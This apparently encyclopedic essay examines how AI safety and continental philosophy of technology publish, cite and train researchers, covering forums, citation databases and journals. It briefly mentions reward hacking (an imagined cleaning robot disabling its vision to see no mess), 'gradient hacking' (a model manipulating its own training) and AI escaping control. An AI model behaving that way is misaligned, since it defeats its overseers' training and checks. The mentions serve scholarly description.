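# Journal, departmental and citation separation between AI safety and continental philosophy of technology

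## AI safety, AI ethics and continental philosophy of technology

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. Continental philosophy of technology is writing about technology in the traditions that descend mainly from German and French thought since Kant. People in both fields ask what powerful technology does to human beings, yet they seem to have little to do with one another. Much of this apparent separation can be checked. Journals and conference proceedings show where each field publishes, staff pages and doctoral records show which departments train and employ its researchers, and reference lists show whom they cite. It is harder to decide who belongs to each literature and which kind of link between works to count.

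### AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the founding question of AI safety early on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote that the field of artificial intelligence aims to create a mind equal to a human one or beyond it, and asked whether such a mind would benefit the world. He described the design features that he thought would make it benevolent, or "Friendly". Part of the urgency came from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave reducing the risk from this "intelligence explosion" as their institute's purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom,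 then at Oxford, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected an extreme outcome, either very good or catastrophic, so he wanted work on aligning such a system with human interests to start before the system exists.

Two years after Bostrom's book, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) recast the subject as a set of problems that machine learning researchers could study by experiment. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system behaved in harmful and unexpected ways. It sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).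 If the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often, the robot has to learn from very little supervision to throw out sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

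Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) as the point at which the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky became a technical programme. But Amodei et al. cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that one need not invoke, and warned that such scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They listed MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", as related groups whose work was more philosophical than their own. They also set aside privacy and fairness as worthwhile subjects outside the paper's scope. The boundaries of AI safety were therefore already in dispute in 2016, including its boundary with what people now call AI ethics.

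### Continental philosophy of technology

Most later writers in this tradition either build on or argue with Martin Heidegger's essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). Heidegger, a German philosopher who denied that he was doing philosophy of technology, asked what relation to the world makes modern technology possible. He called that relation Enframing (*Gestell*), in which people come to encounter everything, eventually including themselves, as stock to order and use. A river with a power station on it, for example, is seen as a supplier of water pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, revised in July 2026, adds that Heidegger saw technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost twenty-five centuries.

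The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon based his account of technology on machines. *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) classes hammers and knives as mere utensils and reserves the term "technical object" for things whose own operation helps maintain the conditions they need to keep operating. His work has gained wider notice only recently. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, draws on both Simondon and Heidegger. *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) asks whether there is one technology or several, each tied to a culture's own view of the cosmos and the moral order.

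Cressman and Simons (2026), in *The Philosophy of Technology is more than Technology*, suggest four questions for comparing philosophies of technology: how each defines technology, what method it uses, what it hopes to achieve, and what view of history it relies on. These questions can also be applied to AI safety. For Amodei and colleagues, the technology is a system with an objective function (a formula that scores its behaviour), the method is experiment, the goal is fewer accidents, and the relevant history is a few years of progress in machine learning. Heidegger would answer all four differently. Fixing all five faults in the cleaning robot would not address his worry, since a robot that serves its owner perfectly still belongs to a world in which the office, the robot and perhaps the owner are resources to manage. The two sides disagree about what the problem is, and citing each other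 more would not change that.

The topics do overlap, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the critical turn in thinking about technology to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans machines for fear that a race of them will replace humankind. Yudkowsky's writing on AI expresses a similar fear.

The division between analytic and continental philosophy is imprecise, and it fits the philosophy of technology especially badly. Analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking philosophy departments, descends from Frege, Russell and Moore. Continental philosophy includes phenomenology (the study of how things appear in experience), critical theory (criticism of society that aims to free people from domination), post-structuralism and other schools. "Analytic" refers to a way of working, while "continental" refers to mainland Europe, where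 many philosophers are analytic. A Cambridge history of recent philosophy edited by Kelly Becker and Iain Thomson places its chapter *Philosophy of Technology* (2019) in the section on continental moral, social and political philosophy. The Stanford entry instead divides the field into "humanities" philosophy of technology, Carl Mitcham's name for the line of Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Hans Jonas, and an "analytic" kind that studies engineering itself. It warns that these do not correspond to continental and analytic philosophy, since "analytic" here means little more than a shared education, and suggests that the Frankfurt School, the German circle that founded critical theory, falls outside this division altogether. Researchers who sorted authors by these two reference works would get different literatures and different counts of how often each cites AI safety.

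### Why AI ethics belongs in the comparison

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. Its founding question is whose values and interests a system serves. A representative work is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for old inequalities that data, firms and institutions have together built into the system.

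AI ethics is relevant here for two reasons. First, Roytburg and Miller measured its distance from AI safety and found that researchers in each field mostly coauthor with others in that field, whereas no published study appears to count citations between AI safety and continental philosophy of technology. Second, they trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific study of how research and invention happen. If they are right, AI ethics has already brought some continental thought to the people who work on AI.

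The evidence for that descent is thin, however. For the link to critical theory, Roytburg and Miller cite one article, on Michel Foucault, a French post-structuralist who did not belong to the Frankfurt School. Ratti (2025) observes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that contributions to AI ethics come from philosophy, human-computer interaction, political theory, computer science, the social sciences and law. Critical theory is therefore one source among many. Mühlhoff (2025) writes in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* that the ethics of AI "needs to forge an alliance" with social philosophy and critical theories, which suggests that the alliance is not yet secure. I think AI ethics is closer to continental philosophy of technology than AI safety is, but nobody has shown by how much.

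Because of that uncertainty, the measured gap between safety and ethics researchers cannot stand in for the gap between safety researchers and readers of Heidegger. In *Existentialists wanted*, Waelen (2026) complains that the wider research community seems to find philosophical work on AI relevant only when it ends by addressing ethical and societal implications. If so, a philosopher asking Heidegger's kind of question would have to present it as ethics to be read.

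### The empirical turn

At the end of the 1990s, a number of philosophers of technology, several of them at Dutch universities, stopped judging technology as a whole and began to study particular technologies, a shift known as the empirical turn. In *The 'Empirical' in the Empirical Turn*, Bosschaert and Blok (2022) reconstruct the movement's objections to Heidegger, Ellul and Herbert Marcuse. Its members complained that these older writers treated technology as a single force with a single character, "Technology with a capital T", and therefore reached much the same verdict on every device and could see no remedy.

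Three groups made the turn in different ways. Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who call their approach postphenomenology, start from one device in use and build theory from it. In his study of obstetric ultrasound, for instance, Verbeek examines how the scan changes what expectant parents see and what they feel they must decide. Andrew Feenberg kept the large theory of the Frankfurt School and combined it with the case studies of STS. In the history of videotex, an early online information service, he found that users overrode the purposes designers had built in. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, from the analytic side, studied engineering practice and asked how an artefact's physical structure relates to its function.

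It is hard to place these people on either side of the analytic-continental line. Ihde borrowed from American pragmatism in order to get away from the idea that technology has one essence, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him and Verbeek among those whom Heidegger greatly influenced. Analytic members of the turn, Bosschaert and Blok note, seem to have put Ihde himself on the list of traditional philosophers whom they wanted to leave behind. Heidegger's defenders disown him from the other direction. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the empirical turn*, argued that postphenomenologists, in dismissing Heidegger's questioning as "classical", keep to a theoretical attitude and so remain inside Enframing without noticing it. (Vincent Blok co-wrote both articles, so the history of the turn comes partly from one of its critics, though he and Bosschaert credit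 all three groups with real insights.)

The word "empirical" is also misleading here. Bosschaert and Blok found no single meaning for it across the three groups, and they call the philosophers' case studies "impressionistic" because the studies lack the fixed procedures of social science. Amodei and colleagues also describe their work as empirical, but they mean experiments on machine learning systems. A keyword search would therefore find a similarity between the two bodies of work that is mostly verbal.

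Whether Verbeek and Feenberg are classed as continental philosophers considerably affects any citation count. Verbeek's postphenomenology is one of the roots of design ethics, whose practitioners try to build moral considerations into products from the start, so including him connects the continental literature to some extent with engineers and AI ethics. Without him and Feenberg, what remains is mostly commentary on Heidegger, Simondon and their successors, and this change in classification alone would probably make the literature look further from AI safety.

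### Four kinds of link

Researchers who map literatures count four main kinds of link. Each count needs a baseline, because a small literature receives few links of any kind, even from people who view it favorably.

Citations have a direction, so they can show that philosophers cite AI safety researchers without being cited in return. They do not show approval, or even close reading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cites Bostrom but steers away from his scenarios. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) cites the 2016 paper, takes three of its five problems, matches each with a real case and looks for what the framework fails to cover. A citation index records both citations in the same way. The absence of a citation does not prove the absence of influence either, because ideas also travel through teaching, conversation and books that an author read long ago and no longer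 thinks to mention.

Two works are co-cited when a later work cites both. Co-citation shows how later writers group works, which may differ from what the original authors intended, and it builds up slowly, so new work hardly registers. It can also mislead. The Stanford entry cites Heidegger on the meaning of technology and, in a different section, Bostrom on AI systems that escape control. A standard count would record a co-citation of Heidegger and Bostrom, although the two passages concern different subjects.

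Bibliographic coupling links two works whose reference lists overlap. The overlap exists as soon as both works are published, so the measure is useful for a field as young as AI safety. It shows that two authors draw on common sources, but not how they use them. Verbeek draws on Heidegger to move past him, while Zwier and colleagues draw on him to bring him back, yet comparing their reference lists would show them as close.

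Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citation because it shows direct collaboration, while citation data are noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers received a work. They concede that their figures measure social and institutional separation, and that some exchange of ideas could go on despite it. Co-authorship suits AI research, where their sample has about three authors for every paper, much better than it suits philosophy. Heidegger, Simondon and Hui wrote their main books alone, so a count of joint papers between AI safety researchers and continental philosophers would be low even if each side read the other closely.

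## Where AI safety research is published

All four kinds of count rely on publication databases, which omit much AI safety research. Work in the field typically appears first as a post on a web forum, then as a preprint (a paper put online before, or without, peer review), and sometimes, months later, as a conference paper. Many pieces appear only on a forum.

### From forum post to conference paper

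The two main forums for AI safety research are LessWrong, a discussion site popular with self-described rationalists, and the AI Alignment Forum, its smaller, more selective offshoot. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of the respondents regarded the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research.

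Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum get a light check at first and uneven scrutiny afterwards. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of how people on LessWrong discuss AI risk, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down, with some users' votes counting more than others'. The Alignment Forum screens members more than posts. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article based largely on interviews, explains that people who want to join must first earn existing members' trust, for instance by writing many good alignment posts on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough. Nobody is required to read a published post closely, and some get several expert readers within days while others get none. Web of Science and Scopus, the two big subscription databases of scholarly citations, do not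 index the posts.

The preprint usually goes on arXiv, a free server that carries most new machine learning research. Its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they do not peer-review it. Papers from AI companies are first checked internally. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through papers and blog posts, and that most of their comments concerned how the work would look. A company preprint may therefore have been read by more people than a forum post without anyone outside the research team having tested its claims. Google Scholar lists preprints and counts their citations. Web of Science and Scopus cover them much less well because both mainly index peer-reviewed work.

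Peer review begins at the conference stage. The leading machine learning venues are conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, recommend acceptance or rejection. The databases generally record the proceedings. Workshops attached to the conferences review papers less strictly and often do not formally publish them, so a workshop paper may be no more visible in a database than its preprint was.

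Many safety researchers do not submit their work for review. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Slow review also discourages submission, as a later section explains. Even when researchers do submit, their audience has often seen the work before the conference. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

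### What the counts include

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure all AI safety research, including forum posts. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, and found that output had grown from fewer than 20 pieces a year to more than 400. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

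That is about three posts for every preprint, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a post can be a few paragraphs long and the same research can appear in both places. Kirchner and colleagues' own study appeared in both, with the forum version titled *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI alignment research*. In that version they report their surprise at an apparent fall in arXiv papers in recent years, which turned out to come from a fault in the data that they then corrected. They also found that six researchers had more than 60 pieces each, so a few authors' reading habits would heavily influence any count of what the forum cites.

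The split between theory and application matters more here than the totals, because theoretical and conceptual writing is the first place to look for any influence of continental philosophy on AI safety. In 2022, most of that writing appeared in the place that the databases do not cover.

These figures date from before the release of ChatGPT. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have since risen about twentyfold in three years, and that computer science departments that used to dismiss the subject now treat it as a hot topic. More students in university departments should mean more conference papers. But AI companies have tightened their control over what staff may publish, and researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years have less patience for writing papers. A new count would be needed to show whether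 the forums' share has grown or shrunk.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the same output as a social practice. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters greatly) and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites: web forums and career advice, the forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. On their account, forums do more than distribute papers. A student might discover the community on a forum, choose a career because of it, and keep reading safety papers there while working at an AI company. Forums would then help train people in the field as well as publish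 its work, which would help explain why authors keep posting when they could submit to journals.

Their study is an interpretation of practices and does not measure how much of the field works this way. It also covers a period when much of the new money came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022. Other donors have since replaced that funding, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder.

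Ahmed and colleagues published their article in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in the issue's introduction that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. So some critics of AI safety, like many of the people they criticise, have found computer science venues inadequate, though for different reasons, and have published elsewhere. When someone shared the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. The first complained that the text was hard to read, and none took up the argument.

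### The review of 383 papers

The most thorough survey of peer-reviewed AI safety research is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025). They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search closed on November 1, 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. To catch important preprints, they added 117 more by snowball sampling, following references from eleven known works. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

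Their search found that the field resembles engineering. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, meaning how to keep a system accurate when its data are flawed. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete technique and only a very small fraction deal explicitly with human extinction. She and Gyevnár conclude that AI safety continues the older safety work of aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and that nobody should equate it with fear of superintelligence.

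That conclusion depends heavily on where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked. The word "robust" brings in many papers on classification whose authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this omission, call the forums "central platforms" for certain communities, and ask readers to treat the findings with caution. A search of Kirchner and colleagues' forum posts would surely have produced a different picture. The review does include a category of purely philosophical papers, on value alignment, the theorised risks of artificial general intelligence and the legal personhood of AI systems. But counting citations from these 383 papers to Heidegger or Simondon would mostly show whether engineers of robust classifiers read them,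 so a count of zero would be unsurprising.

In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged the collection to 1,780 papers, with a cut-off of July 9, 2025. They gathered the additional 1,397 by hand from the output of 35 organisations and series, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the machine learning safety workshops at NeurIPS, and from individual researchers. Some of the increase reflects twenty months of growth, but much of it is probably work that the earlier database search could not have found. They again left out blog posts, this time because posts usually lack useful metadata (the author, title, date and abstract that a program needs to sort documents).

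### Conferences near AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect AI safety (AIS) papers by hand because "there are no exclusive peer-reviewed AIS conferences". For AI ethics, they took the complete proceedings of two conferences that both began in 2018. The Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two scholarly computing societies run jointly, covers the moral and social questions that AI raises and supplied 833 papers. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) focuses on how automated systems treat people and who is accountable for the results, and supplied 937. A paper on alignment that AIES accepted would therefore count as AI ethics in their data, whatever its author intended.

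Two newer meetings come closer to being a home for AI safety. SaTML, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, covers attacks on learning systems, defences, privacy and fairness, so it overlaps with safety on robustness but has little room for questions about the goals of future systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as a sign that people are already trying to bring safety and ethics together, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the gap between the two fields to its members. Neither meeting is exclusive to AI safety, so the remark still holds.

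ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment, is a partial exception to the claim that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its organisers paid reviewers, accepted some manuscripts and prepared a volume of proceedings. But it is too small and recent to be used to sample the field, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used AIES and FAccT to sample AI ethics.

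### The Alignment Journal

Some of the people behind ILIAD are now building the Alignment Journal, led by managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. The founders consider traditional journals slow, expensive and conservative, and say they often lack knowledge of the alignment literature and the problems behind it. They say machine learning conferences are faster but reward short-term gains in what systems can do over understanding, rely on hurried reviewers, and often do not support work beyond ordinary computer science. In their view, workshops filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to show an employer. They consider the forums very fast, but say that only a few posts get deep scrutiny, most get no expert review, and universities give no credit for the reviewing that does happen.

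The founders have an interest in listing these faults, since each one supports the case for their journal. Their criticism of the forums carries more weight than their other criticisms because they come from that community and announced the journal on LessWrong.

The founders' remedy is to pay reviewers. Under a draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week saved against a four-week deadline. A good report on a twenty-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also earn a bonus for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, published alongside the authors' own. The founders tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, at a cost of about $850 a paper, and saw little of the quarrelling between authors and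 reviewers that they had feared. They admit that payment could create conflicts of interest, could look odd to other academics, and would exclude some people who may not accept the money, including many government employees.

Reviewers would stay anonymous while they worked, and the journal would normally publish their names when it accepted the paper. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a paper once it appears on the website. All this was a plan when the founders described it, and they said they would change or drop the payments if the results were bad.

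By September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors, who decide what to accept, and seven advisers. The editors include the MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of safe agents. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped develop the now standard method of training language models on human feedback, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a 2026 Fields Medal. A pooled fund for AI safety is paying for the journal's first year. In September the editors were taking papers by invitation only and hoped to open submissions to everyone in October.

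The Alignment Journal's scope includes some philosophy. The editors list "moral philosophy, including metaethics" among the subjects they especially welcome, along with decision theory, learning theory and statistical physics. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, and it is relevant because any plan to align a machine with human values relies on some assumption about what values are. Every submission must already be available as a preprint, and the editors count papers posted on PhilPapers, the main online archive for philosophy, as meeting this rule. But they say they are unlikely, for now, to review work on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI, and they reject essays that set out a position or an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

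A continental philosopher of technology would have trouble meeting all of the editors' requirements. The editors want claims whose significance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Heidegger's claims would easily meet this requirement because they concern technology as such, not any particular device. Verbeek's study of the ultrasound scan, or a similar study of one chatbot, would be less likely to meet it. The editors also ask for a theorem, a formal framework, a guarantee or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", and for an advance in the understanding of intelligent systems. An essay on Enframing contains no theorem, and its subject is the people who build and use such systems, so the editors could fairly reject it as work on societal impact. The published rules do not exclude continental philosophy by name, but the philosophy they describe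 is much closer to what analytic departments teach.

### What the databases miss

The journal intends to give each article a DOI, the permanent identifier that databases use to match citations, and for its published version to be the version of record. If it succeeds, some theoretical work that would once have stayed on a forum will enter the citation record. It does not accept forum posts as preprints, so authors will have to rewrite them as papers first.

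Until forum posts have their own entries in citation databases, the works they cite will go uncounted. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a safety preprint, includes Alignment Forum posts from 2020 and 2022, a 2019 LessWrong post on "gradient hacking" (the possibility that a model might manipulate its own training), an essay on a personal website, and an April 2026 "shortform" entry, which is a forum note too slight to be a full post. A database that indexes the preprint can store these references as text, but the text doesn't link to any record of what the posts themselves cite. If the 2020 post had discussed Heidegger at length, a search for AI safety works that cite Heidegger would miss it.

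Leaving out posts can therefore only lower the number of citations from AI safety to continental philosophy, but it could raise the rate. Forum authors may cite continental philosophers less often per piece than journal authors do, and in that case a database would make AI safety look more open to that tradition than it is. Posts also refer to other work mostly through links in the text, and often mention a thinker without a link, so even with a complete archive, a program would need to search for names as well as references. Kirchner and colleagues published their collection of posts and papers in 2022. Searching it for Heidegger, Ellul, Simondon, Stiegler, Feenberg and Hui would take little work and give a first estimate of how much the databases leave out.

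## Where philosophers of technology publish, and the journals open to both sides

Searching forum posts for Heidegger's name would show only what AI safety researchers cite. Continental philosophers of technology publish mostly journal articles and books, some in French or German. A few journals take papers from both groups, and any regular contact between them in print should be easiest to find there.

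### Techné and its society

The journal closest to the field is *Techné*, which the Society for Philosophy and Technology launched in 1995 as an electronic quarterly. It now appears online three times a year. The society says the journal favours no philosophical tradition, and the record supports this.

*Techné* published 22 special issues between 2000 and 2019, according to its own list. Five came out of phenomenology or critical theory, covering postphenomenology (2008), the phenomenology of classroom computer simulations (2011), Feenberg's critical theory (2013), Ihde and Husserl (2016), and the Anthropocene (2017). Pieter Lemmens, Vincent Blok and Jochem Zwier edited the Anthropocene issue, a year after they had accused postphenomenologists of remaining inside Enframing. Two others came from analytic philosophy, one on artefacts in analytic metaphysics (2009) and one on "dual nature"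 (2002), the programme behind Kroes and Meijers' work on structure and function. Many of the rest covered a single technology or practice, such as talking on a phone while driving.

No special issue in those twenty years was about artificial intelligence itself. The closest was the 2019 issue on social robots and emotions. Fear of a new technology could apparently prompt a special issue, since nanotechnology had two, in 2004 and 2005.

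*Techné* has since come closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Volume 24 includes Bonnie Sheehey's article on resisting the racial injustice of predictive policing. The same volume has a double issue, opening with papers by Ihde and Feenberg, on postphenomenology and "critical constructivism", Feenberg's name for his own approach. Cressman and Simons's comparison of philosophies of technology is also due to appear in *Techné*. Simons posted it in April 2026 on the PhilSci Archive, a preprint server for philosophers of science, so some philosophers of technology also share papers before journal publication.

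### Other journals, books and languages

*Techné* is small, and the argument over the empirical turn took place largely outside it. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens published their attack on postphenomenology in *Philosophy & Technology*. Bosschaert and Blok published their history of the turn in *Foundations of Science*, a journal mainly about the methods and concepts of the sciences. Postphenomenologists now also have their own journal, the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*, which TU Delft hosts online. It has published a collection called "Postphenomenology in the age of AI". One article is about ChatGPT's interface, and another is about what Simondon's notion of a "technical mentality" means for explainable AI, which aims to make a system's outputs intelligible to its users.

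Authors who stay closer to the classic texts often publish in general continental journals. Nony's *Proletarianization of the Mind* (2024), which is about AI, appeared in *Trópos*, an Italian journal of hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation). It draws on Simondon and on Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who used "proletarianization" to mean the loss of knowledge that people suffer when they hand it over to machines. Safety researchers also worry about people delegating too much to AI, but they would be unlikely to look for the subject under that title or in that journal.

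Books probably matter more in this tradition than in any other literature discussed here. Heidegger's essay has prompted many books of commentary, the latest being Iain Thomson's short *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). Thomson approaches AI through nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, which AI safety writers also often compare with AI. Citation databases cover books less fully than articles, so citations of some of the tradition's most-read work are the hardest to count.

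Language adds a further delay. Simondon's main book came out in French in 1958, but a complete English translation did not appear until 2017, the year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. German philosophers of technology have had their own yearbook, *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, since 2015, which American machine learning researchers are unlikely to cite.

Some of the newest work on Simondon has independently moved towards computing. Coté and Aires (2025) use his concept of individuation, the process by which a thing becomes the particular thing it is, to model formally how an AI system develops. Data, architecture and parameters begin as a "pre-individual milieu" of possibilities, from which the system takes shape. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a computer science workshop held in Pisa. In the same month, June 2025, two sessions on Simondon and AI at an Italian conference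 on science and technology studies drew eleven presentations, according to *AI after Simondon* from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S). A search confined to philosophy journals would miss both the paper and the sessions.

### Four journals that take both kinds of paper

Four Springer journals publish both philosophers of technology and writers on AI risk. In each, one can look for an article on AI risk or alignment and one that uses a continental thinker, and check whether they rely on any of the same sources. Titles and abstracts usually show an author's main sources, but this test is coarse because two articles with no main sources in common might still share a minor reference, such as a machine learning textbook.

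*AI & Society* is the oldest of the four. Its scope statement dates the journal to 1986, while a library record dates the first printed issue to July–September 1987. Both dates can be right if the founders needed a year to get into print. Karamjit Gill, the founding editor, was still in charge in 2024, according to the journal. He and his colleagues describe it as "rooted in the human-centred tradition" of science and technology, and they ask every author for an explicit argument about society. The scope statement mentions existential risks, but the examples beside the phrase are biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience.

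*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, represents the risk side. It argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and remember in ordinary words, are safer than systems trained directly to maximise a reward, because people can give them goals in plain language and read their plans. *Deep learning as machine metis*, a recent article on the continental side, places deep learning in the long history of technology told by the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, an important source for Stiegler. In that history, tools helped to make human beings and then became steadily more independent of them. Both articles concern machines that act on their own, but their main authorities are entirely different.

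The most interesting article in *AI & Society* for this purpose fits neither side. In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatić (2024) gave ChatGPT fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and found that it tidied up the deliberately irregular prose. They treat alignment as the imposition of norms on a statistical model of language, and interpret it through the Moscow school of linguistics, the American analytic philosopher John Searle and Julia Kristeva, a theorist of language associated with French post-structuralism. Their reference list therefore includes both work on language-model alignment and a continental thinker. However, they draw on alignment research mainly to criticise it, since they consider the usual definition of alignment narrow and normative.

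White, Brandt and colleagues, four scholars connected with *AI & Society*, have also exchanged views on AI alignment, trust and predictions of doom. They linked those predictions to a neglect of human embodiment, which is a recognisably phenomenological criticism. No AI safety researcher took part in the exchange.

*AI & Society* allows no more than three references in Curmudgeon Corner, its section of short polemics. An author who argues against AI safety there can therefore cite little of its literature, which would affect any citation count.

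*Philosophy & Technology* began in 2011 with volume 24, continuing the numbering of its predecessor, *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*. Histories that count the predecessor date the journal to 1988. The first editor-in-chief under the new title was Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information whose work had been the subject of a 2010 double issue of the predecessor, *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of technology*, in volume 23. He still held the post in 2025, when the journal invited submissions "regardless of the tradition, school of thought or disciplinary background".

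The journal's editorial team reflects this invitation. Its 2024 *Editors* page lists Andrew Iliadis as associate editor for continental philosophy and media studies, Blok as another associate editor, and Feenberg, Ihde and Verbeek as board members. Twelve of the eighteen people on *Techné*'s advisory board are also on the board of *Philosophy & Technology*. So *Philosophy & Technology* is already a home journal for philosophers of technology, and alignment researchers who publish there come from outside its usual community.

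Volume 38, number 3, from 2025, contains papers from both sides. The Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's online catalogue, lists 33 articles in the issue, including Martin Peterson's *Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem* and Nofie Iman's *Différance and Data Drift*. Peterson's problem is how to measure whether a technology fits human values. *Différance* is Jacques Derrida's word for the way a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, so that the meaning is never fully present. Data drift is the gradual change in the data a model meets after training. It falls under what Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift, the fault that made the cleaning robot dangerous on the factory floor. Iman thus uses Derrida to work on a recognised safety problem. The two titles refer to no common authority, and because the articles appeared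 in the same issue, neither author had a chance to cite the other's finished article.

*Minds and Machines* dates from 1991 (Wheeler, 2011). Its founding editor was James Fetzer, an American philosopher of science. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who also sits on *Techné*'s board, later became editor-in-chief (Minds and Machines). The editors welcome "diverse theoretical perspectives", but only one of the ten subjects listed in the journal's *Aims and scope*, the ethics of AI, concerns the effects of machines on people. The others are about minds, knowledge and programs.

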